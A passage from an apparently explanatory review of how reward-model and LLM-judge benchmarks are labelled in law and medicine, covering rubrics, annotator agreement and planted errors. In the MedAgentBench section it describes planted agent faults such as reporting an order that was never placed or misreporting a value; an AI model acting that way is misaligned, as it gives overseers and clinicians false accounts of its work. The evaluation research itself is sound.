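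However, estimating a vote share takes many votes. Six votes out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 to 90%, and two votes can give only 0, 50 or 100%. Most of HealthBench has just two votes per case. Even then, a builder can report accuracy separately for undisputed and disputed cases, as Borgohain and Mariathas propose. Model X's accuracy is 95% on the undisputed pairs and 50% on the disputed ones, a difference that the combined score of 81.5% would hide.

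## Legal and other professional labels: rubrics, machine scoring and human checks

In law and business, test builders often write a rubric before anyone compares responses. A professional can list the criteria and a language model can do most of the marking. Two benchmarks from 2026, both called LegalRewardBench, divide the work between people and models very differently. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines rubrics, machine scores and checks by law students. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) takes every label from language models.

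| | Huang and colleagues | Franzone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 41 types of Chinese legal task | 100 questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia |
| Pairs | 1,331 | 1,220 |
| Basis of the label | A rubric for each task | One fixed order of criteria for all questions |
| Who applied it | A program or Gemini 3.1 Pro, then a law student | GPT-OSS-120B |

### Rubrics, machine scores and five law students

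Huang and colleagues collected tasks that range from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. Each task had a reference answer, and about 30 language models supplied responses. The labelling then took four steps:

1. Annotators from the legal field wrote a rubric for each task, based on the reference answer.
2. A program or a language model scored each response from 0 to 100.
3. The researchers paired responses whose scores differed by at least 10%, and required the chosen one to rank in the top half.
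4. A law student compared the two responses, and the researchers kept the pair only if the student and the machine preferred the same one.

A program scored the responses in 182 of the final pairs. For predictions of prison sentences, it deducted one point for each month of error. If the court imposed 18 months, predictions of 20 and 34 months score 98 and 84, a large enough gap to make a pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the responses in the other 1,149 pairs against the rubrics.

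One of those tasks asks how a government bureau should collect an unpaid fine of 70,000 yuan. The rubric has three points. The bureau should send a written demand with the amount, payment method and deadline. It should add 3% a day, up to the size of the original fine. If the company neither appeals nor pays, the bureau should apply to a court within three months. The chosen response gives the 3% rate and the cap, while the rejected one mentions only an unspecified proportion. But the rejected response is better on the first point because it describes what the demand should contain. Neither response gives the three-month limit. The rubric has no weights, so the label depends on someone's judgment of which point matters more.

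The checkers were five Chinese master's students in law, not practising lawyers. They spent 560 hours on the task, or about 25 minutes for each pair that was kept. The paper does not give the qualifications of the people who wrote the rubrics. On writing tasks, which come with long case files, the students also saw Gemini's reasons for its scores.

Huang and colleagues ran a double-blind check on only 5% of the pairs, with two people judging each pair independently. In the table, ties count as disagreements. The table also shows the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, the best model they tested.

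| Type of task | Pairs | Two people agreed | Person and machine agreed | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 306 | 76.2% | 81.7% | 91.8% |
| Understanding | 228 | 70.0% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Analysis | 377 | 64.7% | 77.7% | 87.0% |
| Decision | 296 | 76.2% | 82.4% | 87.5% |
| Writing | 124 | 96.2% | 90.0% | 82.7% |
| All | 1,331 | 79.2% | 79.9% | 86.9% |

Five per cent of 1,331 is 67 pairs, of which about six would be writing tasks, but the 96.2% figure for writing requires at least 26. The percentages fit a sample of roughly 125 pairs, so the researchers may have drawn it from a larger pool before they dropped the disputed pairs. Even with a sample of that size, the overall agreement rate has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

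People agreed most on writing, where the material was longest and hardest to compare. If both people in the double-blind check saw Gemini's reasons, as the guidelines for writing tasks specify, those reasons may have led them to the same choice. That would make 96.2% a poor measure of independent agreement.

### Why a model can score above human agreement

Claude Opus 4.7 matched the labels on 86.85% of pairs, while two people matched each other on 79.2%, or 83.9% when ties are excluded. If two people make mistakes independently and equally often, 83.9% agreement means that each is right on about 91% of pairs. That is higher than the model's score, so these results do not show that the model is a better judge than a law student.

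If the agreement figures come from the larger pool, the model was also tested on easier pairs, because dropping disputed pairs removes hard cases along with wrong labels. On the remaining pairs, the student who checked each one agrees with the label 100% of the time, because pairs with disagreements were dropped. The benchmark therefore has no human score that can be fairly compared with 86.85%.

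A model could also score higher by making the same mistakes that the student and Gemini both made. Huang and colleagues found that the models they tested did not favour their own responses more than the labels did, which is reassuring about self-preference but does not test for errors shared with Gemini. Gemini 3 Flash scored 82.95%, behind two Claude models and GPT-5.5, so any advantage for models related to Gemini was not large enough to put them first.

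Some models may have scored higher by favoring longer responses. The chosen responses are a third longer than the rejected ones on average, and almost twice as long on decision tasks. Huang and colleagues do not report the score for a rule that always picks the longer response. The best trained reward model scored 78.25%, below the leading general language models.

Showing the reference answer to the judge raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 86.85% to 91.81%. The gain was largest on understanding and decision tasks and smaller on writing.

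| Judge | All pairs, without → with reference | Decision | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% → 91.8% | 87.5% → 96.1% | 82.7% → 85.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% → 88.7% | 78.9% → 93.9% | 77.4% → 83.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% → 86.1% | 76.7% → 85.5% | 75.4% → 78.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7% → 83.4% | 80.1% → 89.2% | 71.8% → 66.5% |

Part of this gain comes from how the labels were made. The rubric writers worked from the same reference answers, and for sentence predictions the label is the response closer to the reference. A judge model that sees the actual sentence of 18 months only has to check which prediction is nearer. The result is good evidence for giving reference answers to a model that labels pairs, but it is less relevant to a reward model in use, since a new legal question has no reference answer. Even where one exists, a single reference pleading or indictment can mislead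 a judge model about an equally good draft that takes a different approach, which may be why Kimi K2.5 got worse on writing.

### Labels from a fixed order of criteria

To test whether a reward model prefers answers that rest on the documents supplied, Franzone and colleagues began with 100 questions that experts had written about Victorian criminal law, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage from a legal manual. For each question they made six sets of ten passages. Three sets included the supporting passage, and the other three left out that passage and everything else on its topic. Four language models answered each question from each set, producing 2,400 responses.

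GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, labelled every response on up to four criteria, in this order:

1. Did it attempt an answer or abstain?
2. Do the passages support what it claims?
3. Does its conclusion match the reference answer?
4. Does it include the key legal point?

If the supporting passage is present, the first criterion on which two responses differ determines which one is preferred, and an attempt beats an abstention. If the passage is missing, an abstention beats any attempt and the other criteria are ignored. Responses with equal labels produce no pair, so 3,600 comparisons gave 1,220 pairs.

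Lawyers might disagree with parts of the order. When the passage is present, it ranks even a wrong answer above an abstention, although Franzone and colleagues argue that refusing is often better in law than confident, unsupported reasoning. Half of the pairs (610) rank an attempt above an abstention in this way. GPT-OSS-120B labelled about a fifth of the attempts made with the passage present as faulty in some respect, so some of the chosen responses are probably faulty too.

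Another 347 pairs rank an abstention above an attempted answer. While 78% of the benchmark compares an answer with a refusal, only 56 pairs compare answers on legal accuracy and 38 on completeness. The test portion has four of the accuracy pairs and two of the completeness pairs. Its 156 pairs come from only about ten questions, because the researchers kept all the pairs from a question together when they divided the data, so the results are less certain than they would be with 156 independent pairs.

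No lawyer judged any of the responses. To see how far the labels depended on GPT-OSS-120B, Franzone and colleagues had three other language models label all 2,400 responses and then rebuilt the pairs. The preference stayed the same in 91.7% of pairs and reversed in 1.2%. The rest presumably became ties.

| Criterion | Judges' average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt or abstention | 99.9% | 0.998 |
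| Support from the passages | 84.3% | 0.379 |
| Correct conclusion | 94.2% | 0.771 |
| Key point included | 91.5% | 0.722 |

Most of this stability comes from the large share of refusals, which anyone can recognise without knowing the law. Franzone and colleagues report that 99.8% of the pairs decided by the first criterion kept their direction. If that figure covers all 957 such pairs, they account for about 955 of the 1,119 stable pairs, and only about 164 of the other 263 pairs (62%) kept their direction.

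The comparison shows that most labels would be the same with a different judge, but four models can misread a legal passage in the same way. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among models does not replace validation by lawyers. The risk is smaller for the third and fourth criteria, where the judges had an expert's answer to compare with, than for the second, where they had none. In one example, the question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused, and the passage states that the court may do so if the juror cannot be impartial. Whoever labels the answer has to decide what follows from "may", and the four models agreed least on this kind of judgment. A lawyer with limited time could skip the refusals and read only the 263 pairs that compare two attempts.

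### Long answers and short refusals

Refusals are much shorter than answers, and in this benchmark that almost gives the label away. The figures below are average lengths in tokens.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer beats abstention | 610 | 94 | 11 |
| Abstention beats answer | 347 | 12 | 104 |
| Two answers | 263 | 77 | 78 |

If individual pairs follow these averages, always choosing the longer response would score about 61%. That is about as good as the language models Franzone and colleagues tested, which scored 59.3% and 61.8% before training.

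How a model scores a response can add to the problem. Franzone and colleagues used the probability that a language model assigns to each response as its score. The usual method adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of all its tokens:

score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T.

Each logarithm is negative, so longer responses tend to get lower scores. The logarithms for ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each add up to −6.9, and those for 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each add up to −10.5, so the short response scores higher even though each of its tokens was less likely. On their own benchmark, Franzone and colleagues divided the total by the number of tokens, which in this example gives −0.69 and −0.11 and reverses the result.

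Training on the original pairs raised the accuracy of Ministral-8B, a small language model, from 59.3% to only 61.9%. The researchers then had a copy of the model rewrite the short responses to about the length of the long ones. Training on the rewritten pairs raised accuracy to 81.8%, and adding general pairs about the use of documents raised it to 84.9%. The accuracy of Gemma 2-2B, trained on the same mixture, rose from 61.8% to 81.4%.

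These gains may not all come from balancing length. When the rejected response was a short refusal, the rewriter replaced it with a confident answer written without the passages. The pair then contains two answers, and the new one is labelled as worse, though it could be correct. The test pairs were rewritten in the same way, so a trained model could also have learned to recognise the rewriter's style.

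Tests on other material suggest that some of the improvement is real. On 500 yes-or-no questions about US housing law, training raised Ministral-8B's accuracy from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, the model had answered "yes" almost every time. Its gain on 117 bar exam questions was 4.3 points, well within sampling error. Two larger Qwen models improved by less than 3 points on either test.

### Professionals who write the criteria

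Other benchmarks have qualified people write the rubrics and mark responses against them. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals for *PRBench*, a set of 1,100 tasks in law and finance. The legal experts held a JD, the US professional law degree, or its equivalent elsewhere. The finance experts had a master's degree, a CFA (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years of experience. Each expert wrote questions from their own field and 10 to 30 criteria for each question, weighted from −10 to 10. A negative weight penalises a fault, such as citing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

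A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and an independent expert then approved 93.9% of the criteria. Like the Japanese physicians' near-unanimous approvals, this suggests that the criteria were sound, but not that two reviewers would object to the same ones. A more useful figure is the kappa of 0.589 from 101 tasks on which two experts marked the same responses.

A kappa of 0.589 can be used to estimate roughly how often rubric scores rank a pair of responses in the wrong order. If "met" and "not met" are equally common and the experts err independently, each expert misjudges about 12% of criteria. With a rubric of 17 equally weighted criteria, random errors would reverse the order about 11% of the time if the better response truly meets three more criteria than the worse one, and less than 1% of the time if it meets six more. A minimum score gap, like the one Huang and colleagues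 used, helps reduce these reversals.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Its 38 annotators averaged about five years' experience after their last degree, and 45% had a doctorate. Each annotator wrote a task, listed 15 to 60 criteria and marked whether responses from three language models met each criterion. They could not use language models at any stage. Reviewers sent back 41% of the criteria for improvement at least once. When two more annotators in the same field marked 1,127 of the items again, kappa was 0.912.

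Neither project explains why their agreement differs so much. One possible reason is that their criteria require different amounts of judgment. A ProfBench criterion for a finance report is that it "States that vaccines are one of the most successful and cost-effective health investments". An expert has to decide that the report should make this point, but almost anyone can check whether it does. High agreement on such criteria shows that the marks are repeatable, but not whether another expert would have listed the same points.

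Expert annotators spent 10 to 20 hours on each ProfBench task, or 800 to 1,600 hours for all 80. Each task has three responses, so the full set yields at most 240 test pairs. The paper gives no pay rates, but hourly pay often exceeded that of full-time jobs in the same professions.

HelpSteer3-Preference has far more labels because its annotators compared responses directly and wrote only a short justification. Wang and colleagues collected about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries. The specialists were experienced programmers, who labelled code; people with relevant degrees, who labelled science and mathematics; and fluent speakers of 13 languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better).

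Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, but they calculated it after removing outlying votes. They kept the three votes closest to one another and dropped the pair of responses if even those votes were far apart. If five people vote −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the closest three are 1, 2 and 2, so a three-to-two split becomes unanimous support for the second response. Agreement was no higher in the science and code groups than in the general group, at about 0.9 in all three, but the filtering may hide any difference that expertise made.

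The dataset cannot supply medical or legal labels because its guidelines required annotators to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice.

### Language models as expert annotators

Once a professional has written the criteria, a language model can do much of the marking. In PRBench, GPT-4.1's average kappa with the two experts was 0.605, slightly above the 0.589 between the experts. Claude Haiku 4.5's was lower, at 0.535. The experts scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on macro-F1 (0.813 to 0.802), which gives equal weight to the criteria a response meets and those it misses.

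Even a model that matches an expert's level of agreement is not interchangeable with one, because a single model repeats the same mistakes on every response it marks. ProfBench measured one such mistake, favouritism towards particular models' responses. Wang and colleagues calculated how far each automated judge overmarked or undermarked responses from o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1, then subtracted the gap between the highest and lowest of these three figures from the judge's macro-F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 78.2%. More reasoning generally brought a judge's marks closer to the experts' but also increased favouritism, especially towards o3.

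Price matters less when models do the marking than when human experts do. GPT-OSS-120B scored within 1.5 points of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and marking half of ProfBench with it cost about 50 cents, compared with $41 for Gemini. Newer models may mark better than these, but a builder would still need expert marks on a sample to check.

The evidence for having language models write the criteria is weaker. Huang and colleagues asked five models to write a short rubric before comparing each pair. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 86.9% to 86.0% and Kimi K2.5 from 80.7% to 71.8%, while the other three gained about a point or less. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models listed general virtues such as clarity and completeness, whereas the human rubrics named the legal points at issue, such as the 3% surcharge in the unpaid fine example.

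Models have also performed unevenly when assigning expert labels without a rubric. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models the written guidelines from five expert-labelled datasets and sampled 200 items from each dataset. The table gives the best result by any single model.

| Task | Possible labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
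| Type of clause in a contract | 32 | 87.0% |
| Purpose of a section in a court decision | 7 | 47.5% |
| Relation between two names in a financial document | 22 | 73.0% |
| Direction of monetary policy in a sentence | 3 | 74.0% |
| Role of a passage in a biomedical abstract | 5 | 84.5% |

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the models cannot directly replace experts. Their results on court decisions support this for the models they tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025. But they compared the models with the experts' consensus labels and did not have a new expert label the same items. A single lawyer might fall well short of that consensus too when deciding whether a paragraph belongs to the court's analysis or its conclusion. The tasks also involve sorting text into categories, which is quite different from comparing two pieces of legal advice.

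Asking a model to reason step by step lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Letting three models discuss their labels for up to two rounds raised accuracy on all five datasets. Agreement among the three became nearly perfect, but they sometimes settled on a wrong label when one of them had started with the right one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether the label was right or wrong, while the others changed theirs more readily.

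## Errors planted on purpose

A builder can make a test pair by copying a good response and injecting one error into the copy. The edit determines which response is labeled worse, so this works on open-ended questions that have no answer key, and no expert has to compare every pair.

### One change to a good response

Suppose a response to an adult with a headache includes the sentence "Take 500 mg to 1 g of paracetamol every four to six hours, up to 4 g in 24 hours." A builder who wants to plant a dosage error in it might try three edits.

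| Edit | Effect | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "4 g" becomes "8 g" | Twice the daily limit, enough to damage the liver | Right |
| "1 g" becomes "1,000 mg" | The same dose in other units | Meaningless, since the responses are equally good |
| "4 g" becomes "3 g" | A lower limit, which some doctors prefer | Possibly reversed |

A program that only looked for a changed number would accept all three.

The label also depends on whether the original response was correct at the point of the edit. If the response had wrongly given the limit as 6 g and the edit lowered it to 3 g, the edited copy would be safer and the label would be reversed. A mistake elsewhere in the response matters less because both versions contain it.

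Small edits also keep the two responses nearly the same in length, style and format, so the error is almost the only difference a reward model can use to tell them apart. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, uses errors as small as one word.

### Planting thirteen kinds of medical error

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in medical responses to test whether rubrics detect them. They used three benchmarks in which a language model marks each response against a written rubric: HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, and LiveMedBench, which takes its questions from real online cases. A rubric applied this way does the same job as a reward model, and some developers train language models on rubric scores.

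Their list of 13 error types comes from published research on medical mistakes by language models, and a panel of clinicians helped to revise it. The types fall into five groups:

- Wrong facts, such as a wrong dose, a wrong threshold (for example, a blood-pressure target), a treatment that contradicts the evidence, or an invented study.
- Errors about the particular patient, such as a wrong diagnosis, an additional diagnosis without support, or a drug that is unsafe for that person (a missed contraindication).
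- Wrong urgency, such as telling someone with chest pain to wait (under-triage) or sending someone with a tension headache to hospital (over-triage).
- Gaps, such as leaving out an important step or failing to ask for information that the answer depends on.
- Unjustified confidence, such as calling a possible diagnosis definite, or stretching a finding about one group of patients to everyone (overgeneralisation).

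They planted the errors in five steps:

1. OpenAI's o3 answered each question.
2. Two other language models separately decided which error types could apply to the response. A dosage error, for example, needs a response that discusses medication. Only types that both models approved went forward.
3. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced a copy of the response with one error of the chosen type.
4. A program checked the size of the edit and confirmed that it could rebuild the copy from the changes the model had declared.
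5. Another language model checked that the intended error was present, that it could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read smoothly.

A copy that failed a check got one more attempt, with feedback, and the researchers discarded it if it failed again. On HealthBench, 458 of 500 questions had at least one usable error, giving 1,921 pairs in total.

The size limits varied by error type. A dosage or threshold error could remove at most six tokens and add at most six, while a treatment error could change up to 90 tokens because a different treatment often needs new wording. Invented evidence could make a response up to two sentences longer, and an omission could make it up to six sentences shorter. A reward model that favours longer or shorter responses could therefore do well on some of these pairs and badly on others without detecting any error.

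### What clinicians thought of the errors

Farrow and colleagues had 12 reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) check the edits in a sample of 117 HealthBench pairs. The sample had nine pairs for each error type, with equal numbers from three injection models. Two reviewers separately judged each pair, with the edit highlighted, on whether the edit could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They answered yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews and agreed with each other on 69.2% of the pairs.

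These figures imply that both reviewers answered yes on 76 pairs and no on five, and split on the other 36. Since four in five answers were yes, they would have agreed on about 68% of pairs by chance, so overall agreement is barely better than chance. However, 23 of the 36 splits came from four error types: invented evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and over-triage. Reviewers agreed on 36% of pairs with these errors and 84% of the rest.

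In one pair, the edit recommended aspirin for a child's ear infection. Both reviewers answered yes, because aspirin can give children Reye's syndrome, which is rare but dangerous. In another, the edit attached an invented study to a correct statistic about hair transplants. A doctor thought the false citation might persuade the patient to have the operation, while a physiotherapist thought it would change nothing.

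The label on that pair is correct even if the physiotherapist was right, because a response with an invented citation is worse than the same response without it. The edited copy should therefore probably be the rejected response more than 80.3% of the time.

The review did not cover o3's original responses, and Farrow and colleagues did not verify that those responses were correct. When they ran an automated fact-checker with web search on 380 of the pairs, it flagged claims in 55.3% of the original responses as unsupported. They could not tell how many of these flags were false alarms. A builder who wants reliable labels should at least have someone confirm that the original sentence was correct.

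### Errors that left the score unchanged

The benchmarks' own rubrics then scored the two versions of each response separately. The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Edited copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

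The last column suggests that marking was noisy, because the edited copy scored higher on up to a ninth of the pairs despite its extra error. When the same language model marked the HealthBench pairs again, the result changed on 13% of them. If this noise favours either version equally often, some of the 31.1% is also due to chance, and only about 20% of the errors on HealthBench lowered the score for a good reason.

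The next table gives pairwise accuracy for each error type. A tie counts as half right, so 50% means the rubric did not distinguish the two versions. The second column shows how often the clinical reviewers judged that the error could change diagnosis or management, based on only 18 answers for each type.

| Error type | Reviewers answering yes | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | HealthBench Professional |
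|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 84.6% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Treatment error | 94% | 77.4% | 66.5% | 54.7% |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 76.1% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Over-triage | 72% | 67.5% | 57.7% | 51.2% |
| Omission | 94% | 61.5% | 55.1% | 53.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 59.3% | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 55.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Dosage error | 100% | 54.1% | 51.2% | 50.0% |
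| Overconfidence | 67% | 54.1% | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| Additional diagnosis | 72% | 52.4% | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| Threshold error | 100% | 51.8% | 51.7% | 51.2% |
| Invented evidence | 50% | 51.6% | 50.1% | 50.6% |
| Failure to seek information | 56% | too few pairs | 55.5% | too few pairs |

Every reviewer thought the dosage and threshold errors could affect the patient, yet the rubrics hardly detected them. The results for invented evidence are less worrying, since reviewers disagreed about how much it mattered.

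The main cause is that most rubrics had no criterion about the changed fact. Three language models checked the question-specific criteria on HealthBench and, in 66% of cases, found none that concerned the planted error. The figure was 24% for under-triage, 88% for threshold errors and 95% for invented evidence. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that the response should recommend urgent care, but not which of many numbers a response might get wrong. HealthBench Professional had many ties, probably because it has about two criteria per question, compared with eleven on HealthBench.

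Adding criteria alone does not solve the problem. Longer rubrics on HealthBench produced fewer ties, but the extra decisions favoured the edited copy about as often as the original.

Criteria that state the relevant facts work better. Farrow and colleagues also tested rubrics on 490 questions from MedHallu, a set of medical questions, each with a correct answer and an invented one. With a general rubric, which included criteria such as whether the answer was accurate, the three markers scored from 58% for a small model to 79% for GPT-4.1. With detailed rubrics that named specific facts, all three scored between 79% and 83%. This test was unusually easy for the detailed rubrics because the models that wrote them could see most of the research abstract the correct answer came from.

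Farrow and colleagues then added a criterion for each of the 13 error types to see whether naming the error would help. The criterion for invented evidence caught 90.6% of the planted cases. But when they replaced the invented studies in 30 responses with real ones published after 2024, the marker still classified 29 as invented. It made the same mistake with eight of ten older studies. The marker had no way to look studies up, so it was apparently reacting to the presence of a specific citation. A reward model could rank nearly all the invented-evidence pairs correctly by penalising every citation. A builder can detect this by adding control pairs in which the edit inserts a real, relevant study.

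### Faults in an agent's actions

Builders can plant errors in actions as well as in text. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) uses MedAgentBench, a simulated health-record system in which a language model looks up test results and orders drugs, tests and referrals. Each completed task leaves a record of every action and the system's replies.

Ghafouri checked more carefully than most that the original records were correct. Each record had to pass both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter program that checked, among other things, the patient's identity, the dose and whether the required laboratory results had been looked up. Ghafouri made 416 copies from 193 such records, with one fault in each copy. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields or an extra zero at the end of a decimal, to test whether judges were reacting to the fault or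 to any change at all. The harmless edits made little difference.

Six open language models judged each record separately and flagged those they considered unsafe. A judge that flagged everything would catch every fault, so Ghafouri used a measure that subtracts false alarms:

discrimination = share of faulty records flagged − share of matching correct records flagged.

The judges flagged 56% of the correct records and scored about zero when they saw only the agent's final answer, but flagged 6% and scored 0.75 when they saw the full record. Many of the faults did not change the final answer, so the judges could not detect them from it alone. A reward model that reads only final answers has the same limitation, so a builder who plants a fault in an earlier step needs to show the model that step.

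The table compares the benchmark's grader, the rule-based checker and a majority vote of the six judges.

| Planted fault | Number | Grader | Checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Test result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required test result not looked up | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
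| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

Each method missed most or all faults of at least one kind. The grader accepted all 38 records in which the agent ordered a treatment without looking up the required result. The checker missed every wrong code, and the judges missed most misreported values. The checker and the majority vote together caught 97% of the faults. The figures for the grader and the checker look better than they should, though, because Ghafouri had selected only originals that passed both, so neither could wrongly flag an original.

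The majority vote also hides differences between judges. Five of the six caught all nine tenfold overdoses, while MedGemma 27B, a model adapted for medicine, missed four. Some judges detected misreported values but did not act on them. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for verdicts of "safe" and found nine that mentioned a contradiction between the reported value and the record. Similarly, a reward model can score low on planted errors because it gives them too little weight, even if it detects them.

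### Added findings and missing ones

In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 plant one, two or three serious errors in radiology reports, either by adding a false finding or by removing a real one. In a separate step, GPT-4.1 checked whether each change was plausible for the type of scan and the part of the body, and tried again up to five times if it was not. An expert who read 100 of the edited reports still found six implausible. Any reader who knows anatomy can spot an impossible finding, which makes the pair too easy to judge.

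Bologna and colleagues found that automated scores can track radiologists' ratings overall and still miscount errors such as omissions. Ghafouri cites Fox and colleagues, who found that language models judging clinical notes detected added or altered content but were near chance at detecting omissions. One possible reason is that a reader can question a false finding in the text but will notice a missing one only if they expected it.

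The rubrics in Farrow and colleagues' study had the opposite weakness. On HealthBench, they detected omissions better than invented evidence or additional diagnoses, because a rubric is largely a list of what a response should contain. The advantage disappeared without such a list. When the criterion was simply whether the response left out a critical step, the marker caught 2.2% of the planted omissions. Planting only false additions would therefore overrate a judge without a rubric, and planting only omissions would overrate a rubric.

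### Checking that the edit happened

A builder can also have a language model write a complete wrong answer instead of editing a right one. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes how this can fail without anyone noticing. The study tested how well language models judge answers in Turkish and English. For each Turkish item, a language model wrote a correct answer and a false one, and three judges had to choose the correct one. On 500 items written by DeepSeek, the judge GLM was right 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English benchmark.

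The 32-point gap looked convincing. The gap had also appeared in a first run with 50 items, and with 500 items the confidence interval for the Turkish score was 60 to 68%. Ballı developed a three-part explanation for the gap, and an experiment that changed which model wrote the answers seemed to confirm the effect.

The whole gap came from a fault in the software, which used the same length limit for judging and for writing. The limit was five tokens, enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but it cut DeepSeek's false answers down to a few words. The other model's answers went through separate code with no such limit, so the confirming experiment had compared truncated answers with complete ones. When Ballı raised the limit for writing to 300 tokens, the gap disappeared. Using larger samples had only made the measurement of the fault more precise. Ballı found the fault by reading the answers.

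Ballı relates this to the test oracle problem in software engineering. An oracle is a procedure for deciding whether an output is correct, and many programs have none that is easy to build or run. False answers that a language model writes from scratch have the same problem, because a program can't easily tell a broken answer from a short one. But if a program makes the false answer by changing the correct one in a fixed way, it can compare the two texts to confirm the change.

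To demonstrate this, Ballı took 50 sentences that contained numbers and had a program replace the first number in 30 of them and deliberately leave the other 20 unchanged. A text comparison found all 20 without a language model or human reader. This was guaranteed, since an unedited sentence is identical to the original. The comparison can't show that an edit matters. The change from "1 g" to "1,000 mg" in the paracetamol example would pass the comparison. Farrow and colleagues use a program to verify the edit, and a language model and clinicians to assess its meaning.

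For answers written from scratch, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each source before calculating any statistics, and reporting how long the answers are and how many are broken. Reading that many will reveal a fault that affects most items but can miss a rarer one. If 5% of the answers are broken, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no broken ones.

Complete answers can also differ in style. In MedHallu, the correct answers come from research abstracts, and 510 of the 1,000 make full sense only to someone who has the study at hand, often because they use phrases such as "our findings". For those 510 questions, 86% of the invented answers made sense without it. A judge could often find the correct answer by looking for a reference to a study. Farrow and colleagues noticed this, left those questions out and used only the other 490.

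### Do planted errors predict natural ones?

Frick and colleagues object to altered responses because the builder decides what errors look like, and this objection applies to all of these studies. A reward model that is good at finding planted errors may still be poor at finding the mistakes that language models make unprompted. Farrow and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors are less representative of real output, but accept this because planting lets them isolate the effect of one known error.

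For its 2024 CriticGPT project, OpenAI had people insert bugs by hand into code that ChatGPT had written, then used such examples to train a language model to point out bugs. On code with natural bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers more often than not. This suggests that training on planted bugs can help with natural ones. For planted errors to work as a test, though, a model that scores higher on them should also score higher on natural errors.

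In mutation testing, which inspired Ghafouri's method, programmers plant small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. Just and colleagues reported in 2014 that test suites that caught more planted faults also tended to catch more real ones. But those faults were in code and the tests were programs, so the result may not apply to a reward model that reads medical advice.

Ghafouri also looked at natural errors on a small scale. The checker flagged nine of the 587 unmodified records that the benchmark's grader accepted. In all nine, the agent was right not to order a treatment but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. In the planted version of this error, the agent placed an order without looking up the result, so planted and natural errors in the same category can take different forms. Ghafouri used only the grader and the checker on these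 records, so the results do not show whether the six judges would have caught the natural errors.

The detection rate also depends on the mix of errors. The majority of judges caught 87% of Ghafouri's planted faults, but only 35% of the misreported values, which made up about a seventh of the total. If half of all natural faults were misreported values and the rest followed the planted mix, the judges would catch about 65%.

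A different mix of errors can also change which reward model scores higher. Suppose model X ranks 95% of dosage pairs and 60% of omission pairs correctly, while model Y ranks 80% of both correctly. On a test in which four-fifths of the errors are wrong doses and the rest are omissions, X scores 88% and Y scores 80%. If those proportions are reversed in natural errors, X scores 67% on them and Y still scores 80%.

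Builders can reduce this risk by first counting the errors that language models make. Bologna and colleagues planted false and missing findings because these were the most frequent errors in a set of expert-annotated chest X-ray reports. Using several models to plant the errors is less helpful. Farrow and colleagues tried three and got an overall accuracy between 60% and 61% with each, but all three followed the same instructions and list of errors.

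The most direct check on planted errors is to have experts confirm a small set of natural errors in the same subject and test the same reward models on both sets. If the models rank differently on the two sets, the builder can compare results for each error type to see whether the mix or the form of the planted errors is responsible. The natural set needs enough pairs to tell the models apart, since with 100 pairs a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

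## Shortcuts found in published test sets

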